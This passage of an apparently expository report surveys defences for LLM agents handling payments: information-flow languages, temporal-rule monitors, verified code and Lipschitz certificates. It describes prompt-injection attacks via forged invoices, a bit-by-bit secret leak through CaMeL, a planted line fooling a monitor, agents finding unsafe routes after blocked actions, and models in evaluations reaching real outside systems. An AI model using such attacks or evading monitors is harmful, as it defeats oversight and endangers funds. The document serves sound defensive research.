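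In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands examine what each system guarantees. FIDES has a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed agent loop, and it deliberately does not track secrets through decisions that depend on data. CaMeL runs whatever program the privileged model writes and has no comparable theorem. They found a way to leak a secret through it. Suppose two variables, `tmp` and `rich`, both start as true and public, and the program does the following:

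1. If the secret bank balance is above a threshold, set `tmp` to false.
2. If `tmp` is true, set `rich` to false.
3. If `rich` is true, email an outsider.

When the balance is high, step 1 makes `tmp` false and marks it secret. The program skips the assignment in step 2, so `rich` remains true and public, and the email goes out. When the balance is low, `tmp` stays true, step 2 makes `rich` false, and no email goes out. The outsider learns whether the balance is high, although no value marked secret reaches the email tool. CaMeL marks a variable only when an assignment runs, so skipping step 2 leaves `rich` public even though its value depends on the balance. Computer scientists have known of this problem since 1974.

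The standard remedy is to stop a program that tries to change something public inside a branch that depends on a secret. Here the run would stop at step 1 if the balance were high. Whether the run stops still reveals one bit, which most theorems of this kind permit. But CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, so an attacker could repeat the leak and extract a whole secret one bit at a time.

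Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into text in CaMeL makes the result trusted. For the payments agent, this could be worse than the leak, because an account number copied from an invoice might no longer be marked as untrusted when it reaches the payment tool.

### A theorem about every program in a language

They address these faults with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. It has instructions for sending a message to a model, receiving the reply, copying a conversation and clearing it. Every value and every conversation carries a label. If a reply contains code, the code runs under the conversation's label, so everything it computes always keeps the labels of what the model had read.

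The central theorem says that noninterference holds for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. It makes no assumption about what the model replies. It allows one exception, which is that untrusted data may affect whether a run finishes. Let p and q be the distributions of visible results in two runs that differ only in untrusted data, and let Δ be half the sum of the differences between their probabilities. Then

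Δ(p, q) ≤ (chance that the first run doesn't finish + chance that the second doesn't) / 2.

If both runs always finish, the distributions are identical. If each fails to finish 2 per cent of the time, Δ is at most 0.02. A run counts as unfinished if a check stops it, so a forged invoice may still prevent a payment even where it can't redirect one.

Garby and colleagues prove this by considering a hypothetical run that skips every computation on untrusted data and uses an empty value instead. This run is the same for a genuine invoice and a forged one, because it uses neither. It also gives every visible result at least as much probability as the real run does, because it can't get stuck in the parts it skips. Its distribution, whose total is at most 1, is therefore an upper bound on both real distributions at every visible result, and the inequality follows.

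The proof is written in Lean, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. The interpreter that calls the language model is also written in Lean, and the theorems are about that interpreter. This avoids a common weakness, in which people prove one program correct and run another. The proof does not cover the network call to the model or Lean itself.

### Two successful attacks out of 1,296

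Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, on the banking part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. The banking part has 16 tasks, with nine attacks on each. They ran every combination of task and attack three times with each of three models, and Randori resisted the attack in all but two of the 1,296 runs.

In 97 of the 144 combinations, the attack requires tool calls that would never appear in the program for the user's task, so separating the planning model from untrusted data is generally enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both successes. Both successes came from a single combination, in which the agent has to make the payment described in a text file and the attacker has replaced the file's contents. This attack succeeded in two of its three runs with GPT-5.2. An agent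 used only to pay invoices will probably face this case far more often than it occurs in the benchmark.

The benchmark is also too small to support a strong guarantee. Even a perfect score on the 47 harder combinations would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that the agent resists at least 92.4 per cent of such attacks, so any stronger assurance has to come from the theorem.

The theorem gives less protection here than it seems to, because Randori can mark an untrusted value as trusted, which is called endorsement. The planning model decides what to endorse before it sees any outside data. The agent needs endorsement to pay a bill whose details are in a file. When endorsement is used, the theorem still guarantees that secrets don't leak, but it no longer guarantees that untrusted data can't influence trusted actions, which is the protection the payments agent needs most. When Garby and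 colleagues turned endorsement off, the previously successful attack failed, but the agent also completed fewer tasks.

The share of tasks each system completed without an attack shows the price of strict rules:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori, with endorsement | 75% | 65% |
| Randori, without endorsement | not run | 54% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

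With its checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs, but it completed only about half as many tasks as with them off. The comparison with Randori isn't quite even, since Randori applies only some of CaMeL's policies. Girrens and Wang found a similar tradeoff in their own system, SPA, which fixes the whole plan before any tool runs. Its flow checks reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent.

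Such losses are hard to avoid because full noninterference conflicts with the payments agent's purpose. An invoice is untrusted data, but the company wants it to affect what the agent pays. A narrow endorsement is a workable compromise. Suppose the quarantined model may only choose among 256 approved suppliers, and the payment tool takes the account number from the company's own records. An invoice then contributes at most 8 bits to the choice of account, since 2^8 = 256. A forged invoice may cause the agent to pay the wrong supplier on the list, but it can't introduce a new account.

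### Rules about the order of actions

Many company rules concern sequence. A manager has to approve a large payment before the agent makes it, for instance, and a monitor can enforce this only if it remembers earlier events. Temporal logic is a notation for such rules. For every payee p and amount a, one might require

always: if pay(p, a), then at some earlier time approve(p, a).

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) translates rules of this kind into finite automata, which are small tables of states and transitions. A single payment needs only two states: the automaton starts in "not approved" and moves to "approved" when the approval arrives. The monitor blocks any payment requested before then. The rules are written as assume-guarantee contracts, so the monitor can distinguish a failure of the approval service from a violation by the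 agent.

Other systems use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns the agent's past tool calls and its pending call into facts, then uses the solver to check whether they contradict the rule. If they do, VIGIL blocks the pending call, and the solver identifies the events responsible. In one recorded run, an agent processed video for a self-driving car and estimated how the camera had moved. It never validated this estimate, although the rules required it to do so before using it. Each call looked correct on its own, and the final output passed its format check.

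On 152 real agent runs, VIGIL caught 69 of 72 violations and raised 8 false alarms on the 80 harmless runs. A language model that judged the same runs caught 48 violations, with 5 false alarms. Progent, which permits only calls on a predefined list, caught 40 and raised 47 false alarms.

The solver's verdicts are exact, so VIGIL's errors come from the solver's inputs. In one missed violation, the agent ran a script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file, but VIGIL recorded only the call to the script. In one false alarm, VIGIL objected when the agent moved a single meeting, because the language model that translates written rules into logic had dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes. Translation is also unreliable outside VIGIL. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports a benchmark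 on which only 25 to 34 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A company with a dozen payment rules would do better to have a person write them in logic.

Agent-C, another solver-based system, applies temporal rules while the model is generating its output. According to Xiao and colleagues, it queries the solver at each tool call and needs control over each token, or piece of text, that the model produces. A company can't use Agent-C if it rents a model through an interface that doesn't provide this control.

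The largest test of temporal rules on recorded attacks shows how much the rules depend on the log. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed existing records through MonPoly, a program that checks event logs against temporal rules. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval or similar step before a risky type of action. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 71.8 per cent of the attacks in STAC, a benchmark in which each call looks harmless on its own, but also 29.3 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless runs. Two other monitoring programs flagged the same STAC attacks, so a fault in MonPoly probably doesn't explain the errors.

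The main problem is missing data. Neither AgentDojo nor τ-bench records when events happened, and AgentDojo's records contain no approvals because the user sends only one message, at the start. A rule that payments need approval therefore flags every payment, including legitimate ones. On the banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs. τ-bench's rules require the agent to ask for confirmation, and 52.5 per cent of its runs contain explicit permission before a change. A company can therefore record approvals if it designs the agent's work to include them.

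Rules can be more selective when the records contain more information. Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags only payees absent from earlier account data. On the banking tasks, false alarms fell from 44 to 24 per cent, measured on only 25 harmless runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. A single planted line that looked like an account record made the monitor accept 94 per cent of the transfers it had previously flagged. They then required the payee to appear in the answer to a lookup that the agent had made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rates of detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup could still defeat the rule.

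An agent may also do the wrong thing after a bad action is blocked. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which monitors blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the survey rates most of the field's main findings as very uncertain, but the result suggests that the rules should cover every action that can cause the harm.

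### Rice's theorem and systems designed for proof

Rice's theorem seems to rule out this approach. In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether an agent will ever pay a thief. We could then find out whether any program P finishes by applying the checker to an agent that runs P and pays the thief only if P finishes. But Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

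*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) builds a broader objection on this theorem. It concludes that verifiably safe general AI is a "structural tension" between two properties that nobody can maximise together. On this view, limiting the system to finite hardware doesn't help, because one can in principle check any single finite configuration, but no algorithm can cover all of them. Nor can any algorithm always determine in advance whether the next version of a self-modifying system will still be safe. A more capable supervisor wouldn't solve the problem, because it would need verification too.

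The usual reply is that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary programs, because they can choose which program to build. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but points out that one can still construct models from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. It argues that alignment should follow from a system's architecture. Compilers that check data types use the same strategy. They reject any program whose types they can't verify, including some harmless ones, so that every program they accept has the property they check for.

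The payment monitor shows why the reply works. If the agent from Rice's argument runs behind the monitor and the thief's account is not on the list, no money reaches that account whether or not P finishes, even though nobody may be able to tell which will happen. The proof is about a few lines of code around the agent, so it doesn't require predicting what the agent will do.

Gumbau Mezquita partly concedes the point, accepting that the theorem about self-modification may no longer apply if designers restrict the changes a system can make to itself, though the system then loses some of its capacity to improve. But the paper goes too far in concluding that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The theorem rules out an algorithm that gets every case right, but a particular case may still be provable. The company could install a new language model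 every month and the guarantee about account numbers would still hold, as long as the monitor stayed the same.

The paper also proves that any checker that examines a finite set of inputs can wrongly pass a system that behaves well on only those inputs. This is a sound warning about testing, but a proof about code doesn't depend on trying inputs. The proof for the monitor covers infinitely many possible calls.

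A sound monitor does block some harmless actions, such as the payments agent's few payments to honest new suppliers, which go to a person instead. Agents completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and SPA, which suggests that agents with less routine work can lose far more useful work.

The reply also fails for harms that nobody can describe in terms of the system's own data. Critics of formal verification give the example of a program whose ordinary requests trigger an unknown fault in another company's database server. To rule that out, a proof would need an accurate description of that server. The obstacle here is the lack of relevant facts in the formal model, not Rice's theorem.

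### Premise (a) and the payments it still permits

The company can establish premise (a), that no transfer can reach the bank without passing through its checks, provided that the rules use only information the checks can read reliably, such as account numbers, amounts, order numbers and approval records. The checks could not enforce a rule like "pay only honest suppliers", because no field in the company's database records whether a supplier is honest.

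A proof about a short program is enough to show that the check applies the rules, but showing that there is no way around the check requires examining the permissions of the whole system. Only the payment tool should hold the bank credentials. The agent shouldn't be able to run scripts that reach the bank, since the violation VIGIL missed shows how much a script can hide. It also must not be able to edit the approved list or write its own approvals. If it can add a supplier to the list and then pay it, the monitor will approve the payment even though the proof is correct.

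Even if premise (a) holds, a permitted payment can be harmful. The agent may pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, or pay the same invoice twice if no rule compares it with earlier payments. A thief may have taken over a listed account. In the two successful attacks on Randori, the harmful payments were permitted because the user had authorised the agent to pay whatever the file specified. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's developers encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks their system is meant to stop. A spending cap would only limit the loss from such a payment.

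If a guarantee is only about account numbers, premise (a) means that the calculation does not depend on the language model's behaviour. The remaining risk is that the installed code, permissions or hardware differ from those the proof assumes, which premise (b) covers.

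## Checking the assumptions beneath a software proof

A proof about the payment monitor covers its code, but payments also depend on the computer that runs the code and on its settings, libraries and network connections. The trusted computing base is the code, hardware and configuration that a proof assumes to work without checking. For the monitor, it includes the program that checked the proof, the compiler that turned the source code into machine code, the operating system, the processor and the permissions that keep other programs away from the bank credentials. A fault in any of these can let through a payment that the proof rules out.

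A correct proof can mislead for three reasons. The specification may leave out something that matters, unverified code around the verified program may fail, or the deployed system may differ from the one in the proof. Suppose the monitor enforces a limit of 10,000 per payment, and its specification omits the currency. The proof that no payment exceeds 10,000 is correct, but the monitor would allow a payment of 10,000 pounds even if the company meant the limit to be in Danish kroner.

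Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) describes an older example, binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. People had informally proved it correct for integers of unlimited size, but integers in many programming languages have a maximum, which a large enough sum exceeds. Whether this is a wrong specification or a false assumption about the machine, rechecking the proof would not have revealed the problem.

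### A verified library under attack

In April 2026 a programmer set an AI agent to look for bugs in lean-zip, a compression library that ten other AI agents had written in Lean and proved correct (kirancodes.me, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*). One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. The programmer first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers, which are tools that run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. They completed 105,823,818 executions in about 19 hours, with other tools checking for memory errors. The agent also tested 48 handmade files modelled on known attacks.

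The agent found no memory errors in the application code, but it found two bugs in code the proofs did not cover. One was in the ZIP archive parser. An archive's header gives the size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking it against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file whose header gives a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting C++ code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory, but a 64-bit number starts again from zero when it reaches 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum is 23, so the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then copies the file's contents past the end of them. Only 24 of the 2^64 possible sizes cause this, so it would almost never happen by accident, but an attacker can write one of those sizes into a header. The bug affected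 every version of Lean 4 released until then. The LLMbda interpreter of Garby and colleagues is also a Lean program, so it depends on this runtime.

The experiment is encouraging about the verified code, but it mostly tested for memory errors, most of which Lean's design prevents even in programs without theorems. It is weaker evidence that the theorems covered everything important. The theorem about compressing and decompressing, by itself, would also be true of a library that compressed nothing and returned all data unchanged.

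A 2011 study had a similar result. Researchers used a program called CSmith to test CompCert, a C compiler with a verified core. According to kirancodes.me, they found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but some in its unverified front end.

### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen has verified parts of libcrux, its cryptographic library written in Rust. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two kinds of computer. The fault was in a fallback routine for processors that lack a certain instruction, and Cryspen had not verified that routine.

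*On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), by the cryptography auditing firm Symbolic Software, lists further defects in Cryspen's libraries. (Symbolic Software calls Cryspen "CE Labs".) One message counter could return to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, making the software reuse numbers that must never repeat. In another case, a verified decryption routine correctly returned an error, but the unverified code around it crashed instead of passing the error on. Symbolic Software argued that "formally verified" had become a marketing term, and that ordinary testing and code review would have caught these mistakes. It also complained that Cryspen had published no security advisory about the November fault, so an outsider had to file one.

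In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) replied for Cryspen that a verified library can still have bugs and that Cryspen documents which modules it has verified. The recent bugs were in unverified code, and nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Bhargavan also announced clearer documentation and a clearer policy on reporting vulnerabilities.

For comparison, Bhargavan described the record of HACL\*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source code. A compiler turns these into 135,000 lines of C and assembly code and adds 1,800 lines of unverified supporting code, slightly more than 1 per cent of the generated code. In nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found errors in the supporting code, for instance on types of computer that the developers hadn't tested.

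Symbolic Software then looked for errors inside the verified part. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports three, all in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a standard method by which two computers agree on a secret key. One step of ML-KEM multiplies a number x by 3329, divides the result by 2^d and rounds to the nearest integer. To round this way, a program adds half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before it divides and drops the remainder. The program did this correctly, but the specification added 1664, which is the right number for the reverse step. With d = 1, the specification turned 0 into 832 instead of 0.

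A correct program can't satisfy a wrong specification, so the proof should have failed. According to Symbolic Software, it passed because the project's build settings made the proof checker accept that module without checking it. The second error, a missing step in the specification of encryption, went undetected for the same reason, and again the program was correct. The third error was a false lemma that certain 12-bit numbers fit into a single bit. The default build skipped slow proofs, including the one for this lemma. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed the modules as verified.

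None of the three errors made libcrux compute a wrong answer, so they don't refute Bhargavan's statement if "verified code" means only the program. But they do mean that Cryspen had not verified some of the code its table listed as verified. That finding is more useful to a buyer, who can ask to see the proofs run.

By June 2026, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had counted thirteen vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal, and four were in specifications or proofs. Kobeissi, who works at Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library. The Cryspen and Amazon projects differed considerably in how clearly they documented what their proofs covered and in whether they reran the proofs automatically.

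Hax, the tool that translates libcrux from Rust into the proof checker's language, is also part of the trusted computing base. If Hax mistranslated the code, the proof could be correct but would apply to a different program. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) criticises Hax for structural gaps.

### Cheaper proofs about machine code

A proof about the machine code that the processor runs doesn't rely on translators or compilers. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, points out that this approach also works for programs from many languages and compilers. Leip presents a proof that covers a whole program running under Linux on an x86 processor, the type in most servers.

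Until recently, few organisations could afford formal verification. The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a small operating system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory and devices. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Language models can now write such proofs. Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because a small proof checker rejects every invalid proof.

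Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's Claude wrote them in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks and covers 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries. The proofs establish that, for every input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They assume a single-threaded program on a RISC-V processor, a fixed amount of memory and a mathematical model of Linux. Claude also repaired bugs, so some proofs apply only to the repaired code.

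These proofs are much weaker than the one for seL4, which shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Suppose one of the 123 libraries reads PDF invoices for the payments agent. The proof would show that no invoice under 64 MB can crash the test program or corrupt its memory, which rules out a common kind of attack. But the proof would still hold if the library read 1,000 as 10,000. And if the company's server has an x86 processor, it runs different machine code from the code in the proof, so the company has to trust a compiler again.

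In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's unmodified code at the machine-code level. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor description, about three times the length of the whole seL4 kernel. A proof checker can verify the proof, but people have to check that the trusted lines describe the right properties and the real processor.

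*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) adds that a proof about machine code still relies on models of the processor and of Linux, which also need checking. Keles recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved. Under that advice, the seller of the payments agent would write "the monitor sends money only to listed account numbers", a much smaller claim than "the agent is verified".

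### A test network that was connected to the internet

Anthropic measures how well its models can break into computers by giving them exercises in closed test environments. The instructions for some exercises built by an outside partner stated that the model had no internet access. Anthropic and its partner believed this, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which models reached real outside systems this way.

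The earliest known incident happened in January 2026, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) concludes that checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. The first search for affected tests covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth incident among those in August. A wider search of 481 million records found no other case of similar severity.

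The false assumption did more damage because other protections depended on it. Anthropic had run the models without the cyber safeguards of its released products to measure their full abilities, which is safe only in a closed environment. In July, Anthropic regarded the incidents mainly as operational failures. By September it also blamed the models' conduct, but still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute had a different cause. The testers there had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

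The payments company would run the same risk if it relied on a network diagram or a line in the agent's instructions as evidence that only the payment tool can reach the bank. Trying to connect to the bank from the agent's machine takes a few seconds and is much better evidence.

### Auditing premise (b)

An auditor could check premise (b), that the code and its surroundings are as the proof assumes, as follows:

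1. Write down the theorem in full, including the property, the exact program and the conditions. If the proof is about RISC-V machine code and the server has an x86 processor, the seller has to explain the difference.
2. Test the specification. Work out a few cases by hand, as someone could have done with the 0 that became 832. Then put deliberate errors into the program. If the monitor compares only the first ten digits of an account number and the proof still passes, the specification is too weak.
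3. Rerun all the proofs without skipping any module, and list every statement that the checker accepts without proof.
4. Compare the installed program and its settings with the verified ones. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, will reveal even a single changed character.
5. Fuzz the unverified code that reads data from outsiders, such as the parser for emailed invoices.
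6. Attempt what the proof assumes to be impossible. Using only the agent's permissions, try to reach the bank, read its credentials and edit the approved list. Every attempt should fail.

The company needs to repeat the audit because compilers, operating systems and outside services can change after it installs the agent. Suppose someone makes one harmful change to the settings each year. If nobody notices for six months, the payments are exposed for half the year. A daily check would reduce that to at most one day. The company could also run steps 4 and 6 automatically before each batch of payments and hold the batch if a check fails. The payments would then be exposed only to changes made during a batch and faults that the checks can't detect.

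Engineers can usually allow for small errors in physical assumptions by leaving a margin, such as a longer braking gap. Software often has no such margin. In the Lean runtime, a request for 2^64 − 25 bytes didn't overflow the size calculation, but a request for one more byte did, so passing a test at one size was no evidence that the next size was safe. An attacker can also choose the size that fails. A fault in shared software is also present in every copy, while brake pads wear out at different times on different cars.

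By comparing file hashes, a company can check whether it has the exact program that someone else verified. Two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical, and the comparison takes almost no effort. This is a large advantage over physical products such as tyres, where an engineer can show only that a new one resembles those that were tested.

The company can therefore establish the part of premise (b) that concerns versions and settings, as long as it keeps checking them. For the processor, the operating system and the runtime, it must rely on other people's testing and keep the amount of trusted code small. A short monitor that runs on its own machine and never opens an invoice needs far less trusted code than the agent does. That makes a guarantee about account numbers credible, but it doesn't provide a probability. Nobody has the data to show that the remaining faults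 would cause a failure in fewer than 1 month in 6,000, as the seller's figure would require.

A guarantee that the agent chooses the right supplier from the approved list also needs premise (c), because that choice depends on how the language model reads the invoice.

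## Testing whether a language model is smooth enough to verify

Suppose the payments agent has read 10,000 test invoices and chosen the right supplier each time. Premise (c), that small changes in an invoice cause small changes in behaviour, would let the seller extend this result to untested invoices. For a machine, a Lipschitz bound justifies this, because each test then also covers nearby states. For a language model, "small" can refer to numbers inside the network, to wording or to consequences, and a change that is small in one sense may be very large in another.

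### Numbers, wording and consequences

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Layers of arithmetic transform these lists, and the last layer gives every possible next token a score. The network is smooth if this arithmetic makes the scores change only gradually when the embeddings change. A Lipschitz bound could establish that it does.

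Even with this kind of smoothness, texts that differ by one word can have opposite meanings. An agent that understands "You may pay this invoice" and "You may not pay this invoice" has to do opposite things in response, so a small change in its behaviour would be a mistake.

Similar actions can also have very different consequences. On a Linux server, the command `rm -r invoices/old` deletes a folder of old invoices. With a space added before the slash, `rm -r invoices /old` deletes the entire invoices folder, along with any top-level folder called `old`. The operating system determines what these commands do, so no property of the network can make their effects similar.

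A braking controller avoids both problems, because nearby speeds and braking forces have similar effects.

### Why attention is hard to bound

Most language models are transformers, whose central operation is self-attention. For each token, the network scores every token in the text by multiplying together the numbers that represent the two tokens. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these weights to average the numbers of all the tokens.

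Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no Lipschitz bound on this operation holds for all inputs. To see why, suppose each token is a single number and three tokens have the values 0, −10 and 10. The first token's score against each of them is 0, so the weights are equal and the average is 0. If its value rises to 0.01, the scores become roughly 0, −0.1 and 0.1, and the average moves to about 0.67, which is 67 times as far as the input moved. If the other two tokens are at −100 and 100, the same change moves the average by about 57. The ratio grows with the variance of the tokens, and the formula doesn't limit that variance.

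Standard attention has no bound on its sensitivity that holds for all inputs, because it multiplies inputs by one another. Softmax doesn't cause the problem. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that its output never changes by more than half as much as the scores. To avoid the multiplication, Kim and colleagues proposed a form of attention that compares tokens by distance. It has a bound for all inputs, but the bound grows with the length of the text.

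*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that a model's possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded, so self-attention does have a Lipschitz bound in practice. Most transformers also rescale each token's numbers to a standard size before attention, which limits the variance. But this rescaling divides by the spread of the numbers, and according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), it has no Lipschitz bound of its own when the spread approaches zero. Adding a small constant to the divisor makes the bound finite but can leave it large.

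*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) shows that if the numbers representing each token are limited in size, the bound on attention grows at most in proportion to √n for a text of n tokens. The paper also constructs inputs that reach this rate. It then measures the steepness of attention layers on extracts of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, the steepness grew roughly as the fourth root of n. In a trained GPT-2, it could grow faster than √n, apparently because the size of the numbers representing the tokens varied with the length of the text.

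At the √n rate, making a text 100 times as long raises the bound for a single attention layer tenfold. Because layers act in sequence, their bounds multiply, so a tenfold rise in each of 12 layers can raise the overall bound a trillionfold. The sender controls an invoice's length, so an attacker can loosen the guarantee just by adding text.

### What a small bound costs

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tried to build a transformer with a small bound from the start. After every training step, they limited how much each weight matrix could stretch its input. They also removed the rescaling step and reduced the attention scores. Finally, they took a weighted average of each layer's input and output, instead of adding the two as an ordinary transformer does. Adding them can double the bound even if the layer's own bound is only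 1, so ten layers could raise it to 1,024.

On Shakespeare's text this worked well. A small transformer with a bound below 2 predicted the next token correctly 60 per cent of the time. On general internet text, with models of 145 million parameters, the cost was much higher:

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
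| Matrices may stretch inputs by at most 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| By at most 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| By at most 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

The last model needed four times as much training text to match the baseline. Its bound is so large because looser matrices allow larger activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Larger activations make attention steeper, and the effect multiplies from layer to layer.

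With a bound of 10^264, a coverage proof would be correct but useless. In the earlier example of a safety score, a bound of 10 let ten tests cover an input that ranges from 0 to 1. With a bound of 10^264, each test covers an interval 10^−264 wide, so the same input needs 10^264 tests. Computers usually store such numbers to at most 16 significant digits, so a test at 0.5 would cover no other number that the computer can represent.

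Even with a bound of 10, testing could not cover every input. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers for each token, so testing ten values of each number in every combination would take 10^768 tests for a single token. Counting only texts that can occur doesn't help much, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^2,349 invoices of 500 tokens.

The calculated bound is almost certainly far too pessimistic. Newhouse and colleagues obtained it by combining the worst case of every layer, and a single input is unlikely to produce all of them at once. The largest activation over a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, which suggests that the network operates far from that worst case. Tighter methods exist, but Newhouse and colleagues left them for later work. They also found that a lower bound can accompany greater robustness in practice. They compared two small image classifiers, both 45 per cent accurate,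 and the one with a bound of 15 kept more of its accuracy under attack than the one with a bound of 7,619.

A small activation doesn't show how steeply the output changes nearby, and measurements on ordinary text can miss the inputs that an attacker would look for. Some components do come very close to their maximum steepness. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* perturbed the attention scores that GPT-2 and Qwen3 produced on ordinary prompts, and found that softmax came within 0.1 per cent of its theoretical limit.

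Later work has not closed the gap. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certification to models with billions of parameters, but these models classify images and do not use attention. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer whose output changes no more than its query (the token it is processing) does, regardless of the length of the context (the rest of the text). For changes to the context, the paper shows only that some finite bound exists. A payments company would need to know that bound, because an invoice is part of the context when an agent decides what to do about it.

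Brau, Piras and colleagues reviewed ten years of such networks in *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) and knew of no transformer certified against changes as large as certified convolutional networks, an older type of image model, can withstand. They also explain that if the winning option leads the next by a margin M and the network has a Lipschitz bound L, no change to the input smaller than M/(L√2) can alter the choice. Such a certificate does not show that the choice is correct. If the agent confidently picks the wrong supplier, the certificate guarantees only that it would pick the same one for every input within that distance.

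### Certificates for changed words

Randomised smoothing gives certificates without any bound on the network. It treats the model as a black box and changes how people use it. Suppose a classifier decides whether a 20-word email authorises a payment. Smoothing hides 15 words at random, runs the classifier on the other five, and repeats this many times. The majority decision is the answer.

If an attacker changes one word, that word stays hidden in three quarters of the trials, and in those trials nothing has changed. The vote can therefore shift by at most 25 percentage points, so a decision with more than 75 per cent of the vote keeps its majority whatever the new word is. In general, with n words, s of them visible and d of them changed, the largest shift is

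Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words out of n. Two changed words give a shift of 45 points, so the decision needs about 95 per cent of the vote. With three changed words the shift is 60 points, and not even a unanimous vote is enough.

About 50 unanimous votes are enough to certify the email against one changed word with a risk of error below 5 in 10 million. That is far fewer than the 6 million error-free payments needed to establish the agent's error rate, because the certificate only has to show that a vote share exceeds 75 per cent. The company also chooses at random which words to hide, so it knows the trials are independent.

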